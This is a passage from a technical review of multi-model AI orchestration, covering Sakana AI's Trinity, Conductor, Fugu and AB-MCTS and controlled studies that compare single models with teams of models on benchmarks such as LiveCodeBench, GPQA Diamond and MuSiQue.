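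ATLAS partly compares copies of one model with different models under the same orchestrator. On GPQA Diamond, the version that could choose among Haiku, Sonnet and Opus scored 88.4%, and the version that used only Sonnet scored 85.9%, a difference of five questions. Because Opus is stronger than Sonnet, a team that called only Opus might have gained as much or more, but Qin and colleagues did not test one.

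## Coordinators trained to run a team, and tree search over several models

The orchestrator in Team-of-Thoughts relied on profiles that its workers wrote about themselves. An orchestrator can also learn which model to call through training. It tries many choices on questions with known answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI built two research systems, Trinity and the Conductor, on this idea, and in 2026 it turned them into a commercial product, Fugu. It also developed AB-MCTS, a tree search that learns which model to use while it works on a problem.

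### Trinity: choosing a model and a role

The orchestrator in *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, far smaller than any model it calls. The system uses this model's hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that the network computes as it processes the conversation, and ignores the text it writes. One added layer turns the list into ten scores, seven for choosing a model and three for choosing a role. The pool of models contains GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models, one of which counts twice because it can run with or without reasoning.

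On each turn, the chosen model reads the question and all earlier messages and takes one of three roles:

- **Thinker:** plans the work, divides the problem or criticises a partial solution.
- **Worker:** carries out a step, such as a calculation or a piece of code.
- **Verifier:** checks the solution and either accepts it or asks for a revision.

The process ends when a verifier accepts the solution or after five turns.

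### Why Trinity uses an evolutionary method

Training has to set about 19,500 numbers, 10,240 in the added layer and 9,216 that rescale parts of the small model. The only feedback is a score at the end of each run, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning can use such feedback, but each number affects the outcome so little that random variation between runs hides its effect. More runs would reduce the noise, but every run requires several calls to large models.

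Supervised training avoids this noise but needs labels that show the best choice. To label just one choice of model per question, Xu and colleagues ran each of seven models three times on 7,000 questions, which took 147,000 calls. They estimate that labelling every sequence of models and roles over five turns would take about 580,000 times as many calls.

They chose an evolutionary method called sep-CMA-ES, which needs no labels and no gradients. It starts from one setting θ of all the numbers and creates 32 variants,

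θₖ = θ + σDzₖ,

where zₖ is random noise, σ is the overall step size and D holds a separate scale for each number. Each variant runs 16 times. The method ranks the variants by their success rates, moves θ towards a weighted average of the best ones, and adjusts the scales. With a true success rate of 70%, an average over 16 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a single variant's score is very rough. The method can tolerate this because it uses only the ranking and averages over several good variants.

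Keeping one scale per number ignores interactions between the numbers, which greatly reduces the data needed if those interactions are weak. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that they are weak. A much smaller layer, in which each of the ten scores depends on its own tenth of the hidden state, reached 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5% for the full layer.

With similar numbers of runs, reinforcement learning scored 25.3% on LiveCodeBench and random search scored 37.4%. The reinforcement learning method (REINFORCE, one of the simplest) was still choosing models almost uniformly at the end of training. Supervised training scored 59.2%, much closer to Trinity's evolutionary method. It taught the orchestrator only to choose one model for one step and left the small model unchanged. When the evolutionary method also left the small model unchanged, it averaged 67.9% over four tests,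 against 66.1% for supervised training. A simple router could therefore achieve much of Trinity's performance.

### How much of Trinity's gain comes from different models

Xu and colleagues also ran Trinity with one model in every role. In these experiments, every model could write at most 4,096 tokens per call and used its lowest reasoning setting. RLPR is a set of general reasoning questions.

| | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
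|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, all seven models | 61.5% | 88.0% | 91.6% | 40.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 in every role | 59.5% | 75.7% | 90.7% | 37.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role | 46.5% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 43.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in every role | 39.1% | 82.3% | 88.2% | 34.9% | 61.1% |

The full team beats using GPT-5 in every role by 4.5 points on average. But using the best of the three models for each test would average 69.1%, so about 3 of the 4.5 points come from knowing which model suits which test. Only 1.4 points remain for choosing a model by question or mixing models within a question. The orchestrator can easily recognise the test, since a simple classifier could identify which of the four tests a question came from, without error, using the orchestrator's hidden state.

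Trinity and the single models did not use equal numbers of tokens. One baseline gave single models a limit of 20,000 tokens, to match Trinity's five turns of 4,096, but a higher limit doesn't make a model write more. On MATH-500, Gemini wrote about 1,150 tokens per problem under this limit, while Trinity wrote about 2,850. On MMLU, a majority vote over five Gemini answers scored 91.6%, the same as Trinity.

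Without the token limits, Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 alone scored 83.8%, a difference of about four problems out of 175. When Trinity was limited to two turns, it scored 82.3%, below GPT-5.

### The Conductor: writing a workflow

Trinity can choose which model works next and assign it a role, but it can't give more specific instructions. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Conductor, a model with 7 billion weights that writes those instructions. It plans a whole workflow of up to five steps before any worker starts. Each step consists of a subtask, the ID number of the worker that should do it, and an access list of the earlier answers that the worker can read.

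One example question asks for a program that counts the "complete" subarrays of an array, meaning the unbroken stretches that contain every distinct value in the array. The array [1, 2, 2] has two, [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2]. The Conductor wrote this workflow:

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier answers it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient counting algorithm | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Write that algorithm in Python | All |

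The last worker's output is the final answer. The Conductor can also change the access lists so that several workers attempt the question separately and a final worker compares their answers.

Its reward during training has three levels:

- 0 if the software can't read the workflow,
- 0.5 if the workflow runs but gives a wrong answer,
- 1 if the final answer is right.

The Conductor writes 64 workflows for each training question, and the training method, GRPO, compares each reward r with the others in the group:

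A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

If 16 of a question's 64 workflows are right and the other 48 run but give wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.217. Each right workflow then gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58, so training makes the right workflows more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 64 earn the same reward, the question contributes nothing to training. Training took 200 rounds of four questions each, drawn from 960 problems, for a total of 51,200 workflows.

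Reinforcement learning worked much better for the Conductor than in the Trinity experiments. This is probably because the Conductor starts as a language model that can already write a sensible plan, especially with example workflows in its prompt, while Trinity's added layer has to learn its choices from scratch. When Nielsen and colleagues removed the examples from the Conductor's prompt, its LiveCodeBench score after training fell from 64.3% to 54.9%.

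The instructions also mattered most on LiveCodeBench. A version that gave every worker the same request to solve the question scored 58.6% there, but lost less than a point on MATH-500, MMLU and RLPR. Coding problems have many format and efficiency requirements, so a worker can gain more from a precise subtask.

### The Conductor's lead when workers can reason

Nielsen and colleagues tested the Conductor under the same tight limits as Trinity, and again with long reasoning allowed. The next table compares the Conductor with the best single worker on each test. BigCodeBench contains Python tasks that use many library functions.

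| | Best worker, tight limits | Conductor, tight limits | Best worker, long reasoning | Conductor, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 66.7% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5% | 64.3% | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.3% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 35.8% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 37.9% |

When the workers can reason at length, the Conductor's lead falls from 20 points to 2.5 on AIME and from 6.8 to 1 on LiveCodeBench. A worker with a tight reasoning limit benefits from a separate planner and checker because it has little room to plan and check for itself. Much of the gain under tight limits therefore comes from extra computation, which a single model can also use. The long-reasoning baselines are hard to beat because Nielsen and colleagues used each model's highest score from their own runs and public leaderboards.

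On MMLU, where costs were compared under the tight limits, the Conductor scored 93.1% at 0.9 cents per question, while a vote over five GPT-5 answers scored 91.3% at 1.4 cents. This is a real advantage, though MMLU mostly tests knowledge and leaves little room for longer reasoning to help.

To separate the workflow from the mix of models, Nielsen and colleagues replaced every worker with GPT-5, with long reasoning allowed.

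| | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 90.8% | 32.8% | 82.3% |
| Conductor with only GPT-5 | 93.3% | 33.5% | 82.6% |
| Conductor with all workers | 93.3% | 37.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 78.3% | 37.5% | 84.8% |

The workflow accounts for the whole gain on AIME. On BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, it adds less than a point, and using other models adds 4 to 5 points. But Gemini is the best model on the team for those two tests, so the full team should be compared with Gemini rather than with copies of GPT-5. The team beats a single Gemini answer by 0.4 points on BigCodeBench, about half a problem, and by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond, about five questions. A Conductor that called only Gemini might also have gained part of those 2.7 points.

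Training was most useful for learning which workers to avoid. Nielsen and colleagues replaced the Conductor with GPT-5 and Gemini, neither trained to coordinate, and kept the three strongest workers. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini reached 87.6%, as good as the trained Conductor. On LiveCodeBench, the two replacements scored 67.4% and 70.3%, far below the Conductor's 83.9% and below GPT-5 working alone. They relied on Claude Sonnet 4, which is weak on these problems, and had no feedback to correct this, whereas the Conductor had trained on older LiveCodeBench problems.

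Nielsen and colleagues later let the Conductor read the result of its own workflow and plan another one. This raised its BigCodeBench score from 37.8% to 40.0%, a gain of three problems, under the tight limits and with fewer than twice as many calls. The Conductor had learned in training to favour GPT-5 for code, but after poor results it gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini.

### Fugu and Fugu-Ultra

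Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of the commercial system that appeared in June. Users call each version as if it were a single model.

Fugu is a router that builds on Trinity but has no roles. For each input, it computes a hidden state, scores the available workers, and has the best-scoring one answer. It doesn't write any text first, so it takes about as long as calling that worker directly.

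Its training begins with questions that have known answers. Every worker attempts each question several times, and the software turns the average rewards into target probabilities:

p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(r̄ᵢ/τ).

Here r̄ⱼ is worker j's average reward, the sum runs over all workers, and τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. With τ = 0.2 and average rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the targets are 72%, 26% and 2%. These targets train Fugu to treat the second worker as a reasonable choice but not the third, whereas a label naming only the best worker would not distinguish the two. In the second stage, the evolutionary method from Trinity improves Fugu's choices on complete coding jobs, where a worker may reason well but use tools badly.

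Fugu treats each new result in a multi-step job as a new input, so it can change workers along the way. On Terminal-Bench, it often had GPT-5.5 build a solution and then switched to Claude Opus 4.8 for debugging.

Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and uses the same reward. It plans up to five steps for workers that include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each worker can use tools, but within a workflow it can see another worker's actions only if the access list permits it. Without this restriction, the first worker's approach would steer all the others, and they would add little. Workers can see earlier workflows in the same conversation, so they don't have to repeat old searches.

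In one software repair, Opus followed an error message through the server code without finding the fault. GPT-5.5 then looked at the problem afresh and found the fault in the client program, and Opus wrote the fix. This shows how a second model can help, but a fresh copy of Opus might have found the fault too.

### Fugu's scores against its workers

The table shows percentage scores for both versions and three of their workers. LiveCodeBench Pro has harder contest problems, CharXiv has questions about scientific charts, and SciCode tests scientific programming. τ³ Banking simulates conversations with bank customers, and the last two tests require a model to find and use information in long texts.

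| | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 88.5 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
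| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| τ³ Banking | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 8.4 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| MRCR v2 | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 94.8 | 84.9 |

Fugu-Ultra beats all three workers on seven of the eleven tests. Its average is 3.9 points higher than that of GPT-5.5, the best worker overall, but only 1.5 points higher than the average of the top worker scores on each test. Trinity had a similar lead in the same comparison.

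Choosing one worker, as Fugu does, is often enough. Fugu scores 92.9% on LiveCodeBench, and Fugu-Ultra, which runs a five-step workflow, scores 93.2%. The two tie on GPQA Diamond, and Fugu scores higher on SciCode, τ³ Banking and Long Context Reasoning. On these tests, the workflow adds cost but little or no accuracy.

SWE-Bench Pro is the clearest exception. Fugu-Ultra leads Fugu by 14.7 points there, and it leads Opus by 4.5 points, or about 33 of the 731 tasks. Fugu scores about 10 points below Opus, so sending every task to Opus would have done much better. Fugu's score is close to GPT-5.5's, which suggests that it may have sent too many tasks to that model. Claude Fable 5, a stronger single model outside the pool, scores 80.3%, well above Fugu-Ultra.

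A single worker also wins on other benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beats both versions on MRCR v2, leading Fugu by 8.2 points. Fugu-Ultra is slightly behind Gemini on SciCode and behind GPT-5.5 on Long Context Reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fugu-Ultra leads Opus by 0.2 points, or five of 2,500 questions.

### Different test set-ups and missing controls

Most of the workers' scores come from their developers or from public leaderboards, so the workers and Fugu often ran with different software. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu used a deliberately simple program for editing code, while the workers' scores come from their developers. If the developers used better programs, that could explain part of Fugu's deficit against Opus, and it would make Fugu-Ultra's lead more impressive.

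On two other tests, the differences in testing may favour Fugu. Sakana AI fixed the LiveCodeBench grader, which had rejected valid programs that read their input in a certain way, but took the workers' scores from Vals AI. If Vals AI's grader had the same fault, some of Fugu's lead of almost 5 points comes from the fix. For SciCode, Sakana AI updated software packages that had made correct solutions fail, and again compared Fugu's results with scores from an outside leaderboard.

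The comparison on LiveCodeBench Pro is cleaner because the company ran the worker models itself. Fugu-Ultra scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5, and Fugu scored 0.6 points lower than GPT-5.5.

The report has no comparison at equal tokens or equal cost, and it doesn't test Fugu-Ultra with only copies of its best worker. All models used their maximum reasoning setting, but one Fugu-Ultra answer can include five calls at that setting. Its lead on SWE-Bench Pro could therefore come from combining different models, from the workflow, or from more computation on each task.

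An experiment in automated research comes closest to comparing the systems on a fixed budget. Each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, with the same computing time for each experiment. Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774 bits per byte over three runs, and the best single model reached 0.9781. The difference is less than half the standard deviation across Fugu-Ultra's runs, so it could easily be chance. The budget also excluded the computation used by each system's own language models.

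Fugu-Ultra had a larger lead when each system wrote programs to recover the reading order of 25 old Japanese letters with characters scattered over the page. With the same search procedure, Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the best single model scored 0.642, and Fugu scored 0.473. The search gave every system many attempts, so Fugu-Ultra's lead doesn't come only from making several attempts to a single model's one, but it still used more model calls at each step.

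### Fugu Ultra v2 and Fugu Max

Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced two successors in September. Fugu Max uses many open and specialised models and is designed for low cost, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output. Fugu Ultra v2 is designed for the highest scores. By the company's own figures, Ultra v2 has the best or joint-best result on five of eight tests, one of which is an internal test of the company's coding work. On Chartography, a test of reading charts and data, it scores 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Claude Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5.

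These results show that a team can beat strong models it doesn't include, since neither Fable 5 nor GPT-6 Astra is in Ultra v2's pool. They are weaker evidence that the team beats its own best member. The announcement doesn't list the pool, so the large lead on Chartography could come from coordination or from one worker that reads charts unusually well. A team may also use more tokens per task, so prices per token aren't enough to compare costs.

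### AB-MCTS: widen, deepen or switch model

The trained orchestrators learn general strategies from many questions. AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search) needs no training and learns only from its progress on the current problem. It builds a tree of complete answers, whereas Tree of Thoughts rates partial solutions. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests a program passes.

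Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, describe how the search grows this tree:

1. Starting from the problem, the search either asks for a new answer or moves to an existing one.
2. If it moves to an existing answer, it chooses again between asking for a new revision of that answer and moving to an earlier revision.
3. When it asks for a new answer or revision, the model writes one, using the earlier answers on that branch and their test results.
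4. The new score updates the estimates for every answer above it in the tree.

The search can widen the tree by generating a new answer to the original problem, or deepen it by revising an existing answer. It selects an option by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for the score each option might give, draws one random value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw.

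Suppose revisions of one program have scored 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, while two fresh attempts scored 0.2 and 0.9. Draws for another revision will mostly be near 0.63, while those for a fresh attempt will vary much more. The search will therefore usually revise but sometimes start again. As scores accumulate, the distributions narrow and the search settles on the better option.

Misaki and colleagues compared this with simpler methods at 128 calls per problem, and the table shows their results for GPT-4o. Standard tree search adds five answers each time it expands a branch. CodeContest is a set of programming contest problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

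| | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 37.8% | 37.9% | 15.0% |
| Revising one answer repeatedly | 37.8% | 30.1% | 8.7% |
| Standard tree search | 36.7% | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| AB-MCTS, mixed-model version | 38.9% | 40.6% | 12.3% |

AB-MCTS gained 1 to 3 points over repeated sampling on the coding tests. On ARC-AGI, repeated sampling did better, probably because revising an answer helps little when its basic idea is wrong. With DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, AB-MCTS eventually overtook repeated sampling on these puzzles too.

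The version for several models also uses Thompson sampling to choose which model will generate each new answer, with a separate distribution for each model. It tries all the models early on and then favours those that score well on the current problem.

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test on 120 puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. The models wrote each puzzle's rule as a Python program, and the search scored each program by how many of the puzzle's examples it reproduced. Each method could make up to 250 model calls per puzzle.

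| | Puzzles with at least one right program |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, repeated sampling | 23% |
| o4-mini, AB-MCTS | 27.5% |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, AB-MCTS | over 30% |

Better search with one model solved about five more puzzles, and adding two models solved a few more. DeepSeek-R1 did poorly alone but helped the team. On one puzzle that no single model solved, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, which DeepSeek-R1 used to write a correct one. However, a difference of a few puzzles out of 120 is uncertain, and the methods were matched on number of calls, not on cost.

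These figures measure coverage, whereas ARC-AGI-2 normally allows only two answers. When a simple rule favouring high scores and later attempts picked two programs from the three-model search, the result was 19.2%, or 23 puzzles. This step lost more than a third of the puzzles for which the search had found a right program. A program can reproduce every example in a puzzle and still contain the wrong rule, so the score that guides the search can't always identify the right program. Sakana AI suggests closing this gap with better reward models or a language model as judge.

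## Controlled comparisons: extra computation, extra structure or different models

When Fugu-Ultra beats its workers, the gain could come from extra computation, its workflow, the mix of models or its training in choosing among them. A controlled test adds these factors one at a time.

### Five set-ups, one change at a time

| Set-up | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| One call to the best member | – |
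| The best member with the team's whole budget | Extra computation |
| Copies of the best member in the team's structure | Roles, messages and a rule for combining answers |
| A random mix of models in that structure | Different weights |
| A chosen mix in that structure | A good match between models and questions or roles |

The fourth row changes model quality as well as model diversity, because a random mix usually brings in weaker models. Suppose a team of copies of model A scores 80%, a team of copies of model B scores 70%, and a team that mixes the two scores 77%. The mixed team beats the 75% average of the other two, so combining different models helped, but a user would do better with copies of A. Many papers report only the comparison with the average.

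The rule for combining answers has to stay the same from the third row down. Maryanskyy and colleagues found that having a judge pick one answer beat synthesis on all 42 of their tasks, so changing both the rule and the models could easily hide the effect of the models.

Few of the systems described so far have results for every row. Self-MoA and Fusion's test of Opus with itself both provide results for the third row, but Team-of-Thoughts does not. The router results concern only the choice of model.

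### Tokens, calls, money and time

The second row depends on how the test measures the budget. Suppose a question comes with a 3,000-token document, and a model writes 100 tokens per second at a price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The table compares three ways of writing 10,000 tokens. In the last one, each step also reads a 200-token summary of every earlier step.

| | Calls | Tokens read | Cost | Time |
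|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain of reasoning | 1 | 3,000 | 5.3 cents | 100 seconds |
| Five separate attempts at once | 5 | 15,000 | 6.5 cents | 20 seconds |
| Five steps in order | 5 | 17,000 | 6.7 cents | 100 seconds |

The three methods write the same number of tokens, but a 20-second limit would cut the long chain to 2,000 tokens without shortening the separate attempts. Allowing each method the same number of calls would give the single model four more chains. Prices matter most in mixed teams. If a second model costs a fifth as much, 5.3 cents buys 20 of its 2,000-token attempts. An equal-money test therefore favours teams of cheap models, while an equal-token test favours expensive ones.

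### One model against teams of copies at equal thinking tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared the second and third rows. They fixed the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes as intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers don't count towards this number, which slightly favours teams because the messages between their members aren't counted.

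The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and from MuSiQue, where each of the 1,175 questions required four linked facts. Every team consisted of copies of one model, in one of five designs:

- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into ordered steps, a worker carries out each step after reading the earlier results, and an aggregator gives the final answer.
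- **Subtasks:** workers solve independent parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two copies answer and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** several copies answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two tests.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One call | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
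|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A single call scored 3 points higher than the best team with a budget of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3 points higher with 10,000. The smaller gap does not reflect equal token use, because the budget was only an upper limit. With 10,000 tokens allowed, Qwen3 alone generated about 1,460 per MuSiQue question and scored 27.1%, while its debate team generated about 4,470 and scored 24.4%.

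Qwen3's lead over the sequential team on MuSiQue is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 tokens, Qwen3 alone correctly answered 96 questions that the team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 60 that Qwen3 got wrong. Two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. These counts are more reliable than the paper's confidence intervals, some of which don't contain the scores they were reported for.

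Tran and Kiela also checked whether the right answer appeared in the reasoning. On the 96 questions that only the single call got right, it appeared in 63.5% of the single model's reasoning and 28.1% of the team's. On the other 60, it appeared in 18.3% of the single model's and 56.7% of the team's. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered about twice as many names and places when it worked as a team. This broader search sometimes found an answer that one call missed, but it also drifted away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single Flash call got right, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

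Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest exception. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens allowed, debate scored 47.0% and a single call scored 41.9%. A longer prompt with instructions to list ambiguities and weigh two interpretations before answering raised the single-call score to 45.5%. The same prompt lowered Qwen3's scores.

Stronger models did not change the overall result. When the researchers removed the token limit and tested five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue, the single call matched or beat the sequential team with every version. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a team.

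*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result when the number of model calls, rather than tokens, is equal. After a search for better instructions, a single agent improved by 9.7 points and a team with separate roles by 11.2, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.80). Even when the team could use two to three times as much computation, both succeeded on 73.9% of the tasks.

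### Budgets that Gemini did not keep

The researchers could stop the two open models' reasoning at the limit, but for Gemini they had to use a setting that Google describes as a guide, not a hard cap. They recorded the number of thinking tokens that Google's service reported and estimated the number from the length of the visible reasoning. The table compares the two counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | Allowed | Reported | Estimated from visible text | Accuracy |
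|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES, one call | 100 | 84 | 197 | 36.8% |
| FRAMES, sequential team | 100 | 281 | 599 | 65.4% |
| MuSiQue, one call | 1,000 | 816 | 390 | 41.3% |
| MuSiQue, debate | 1,000 | 661 | 760 | 44.4% |

On FRAMES, the team led by almost 29 points but used about three times as many tokens by either measure. Exceeding the token limit in this way explains much of the teams' advantage at the smallest token budget, where debate beat a single call by 8 points on average, but by only about 2 with the open models, which kept to the limit.

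On MuSiQue, debate used fewer tokens than one call by the service's count, but almost twice as many by a count of the visible text. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the service reported 1,687 tokens per question for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 359 were visible, and the visible text had stopped growing once the limit reached about 1,000. Tran and Kiela suspect that the service counts reasoning that it doesn't show. If so, the reported number is closer to the real computation, and debate's lead in the last row is not due to extra computation.

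The systems were compared by requested budget because it was the only quantity that could be set. This makes the Gemini results easy to repeat, but the computation used for two equal requests can differ by a factor of three.

### The Data Processing Inequality argument

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason why one model should do at least as well as a team of copies. It has five steps:

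1. Let Y be the correct answer and C everything the single model can use, including the question, any documents and its own reasoning.
2. The messages M that pass between team members are a function of C, possibly with some randomness. They have no other connection to Y.
3. The Data Processing Inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any.
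4. A model that has C can write M itself and then apply whatever rule the team uses to get from M to an answer. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible with M.
5. So one model can match or beat the team, provided it makes perfect use of C.

The third and fourth steps are mathematically sound, but real models are far from meeting the condition in the fifth. In the counting problem from the first section, the question alone determines the answer, 400, so an ideal reader would always get it right. A real model has the same information but may answer 466 because it lacks the computation to use it, and the inequality has no term for computation.

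For the same reason, the argument can't show whether a team or a single model does better when both use the same number of tokens. In the fourth step, the single model has to write the team's messages before it can use them, which may take as many tokens as the team used. The second step also simplifies the experiment, because in most teams the aggregator received the original question along with the messages.

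Tran and Kiela recognise that models use their context imperfectly, and predicted that a team would do better than a single call once the context was bad enough. They had Qwen3 write its reasoning, replaced some of the tokens in that reasoning with random ones, and then had it answer. The team did better only when the damage was far worse than a model would normally encounter. With 70% of the tokens replaced, the single call's score on MuSiQue fell from 26.0% to 20.0%, while the sequential team's fell only from 22.9% to 22.5%. Adding 30 irrelevant sentences did much less damage, and the single call still led by 25.6% to 23.3%.

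### When the second model knows something else

The argument fails for mixed teams at the fourth step. Suppose the question is when a minor bridge opened, and the first model can narrow the date to four equally likely years, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. A copy of the model has the same four years to choose from, but a different model that learned the date in training can send a message that removes both bits. The first model could not have worked out the date itself, however many tokens it wrote, because the fact isn't in its weights.

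The second step fails too, since the message now depends on the second model's weights as well as on C. For a reader that keeps C and adds the second model's message M₂, information theory gives

I(Y; C, M₂) ≥ I(Y; C).

An extra message can never hurt an ideal reader, so by this reasoning a mixed team that shares everything should never lose. Real readers can do worse with extra messages, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in Kim's experiment when it scored lower with answers from three weaker models than with no help. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect mixed teams to win or lose in practice. The outcome depends on how often the second model has information the first lacks, and on whether the reader can recognise it. Tran and Kiela tested no mixed teams, so their results are not direct evidence on this question.

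### A random mix: debate between two models

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, first compared five debate methods with simpler uses of the same model. The comparison covered four models and nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, with about six calls per question. Each debate method significantly outperformed a single chain of thought in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. Majority voting was usually better than both debate and a single chain of thought.

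They then changed four of the methods so that each call went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, with equal probability. The prompts and the structure stayed the same. The table shows average scores over the nine tests.

| Debate method | Copies of GPT-4o-mini | Copies of Llama | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
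| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixed teams gained 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two same-model teams. Compared with teams made up only of GPT-4o-mini, the mixed teams scored 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 points higher with three methods and 1.7 points lower with AgentVerse. A single chain of thought from GPT-4o-mini, which takes only one call, averages 77.0% over the same tests, slightly more than the best mixed team.

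*PACE* (2026), which classifies published comparisons by the baseline they use, notes that the table of mixed results contains no majority vote. Other results in the paper include one. Society of Minds, the debate method by Du and colleagues described earlier, did not include an instruction for its members to reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues added one in a further experiment, and the scores then cover four of the five rows in the list of controls. The averages below are for the seven tests where a vote is possible.

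| | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one chain of thought | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, majority vote | 80.4% |
| Debate among copies of GPT-4o-mini | 80.5% |
| The same debate with a random mix of GPT-4o-mini and Llama | 82.1% |

Extra computation added 1.4 points, the debate structure added almost nothing, and a second model added 1.6. Here the mix of models beat its best member with about the same number of calls, although Llama alone averages only 71.4% with chain of thought. Llama is slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, but using the better model's vote on each test raises the baseline only to 80.6%.

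The second model helped most on tests of knowledge and general reasoning. Compared with copies of one model, the mix scored 3.1 points higher on MMLU, 2.9 on MMLU-Pro and 3.2 on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. It scored 0.6 points lower on MATH and slightly lower on both programming tests. This pattern is consistent with a second model mainly contributing facts that the first one lacks. A majority vote over answers from both models would have shown whether the debate was needed.

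### A chosen mix: X-MAS

*X-MAS* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the last row, a good match between models and roles. It first tests 27 models on five jobs that occur in teams: answering, revising, combining answers, planning and evaluating. Each job is tested separately in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance. No model was best at every job in every field, and small models sometimes came first. Among the 20 non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B was the best at revising code, ahead of versions up to ten times its size.

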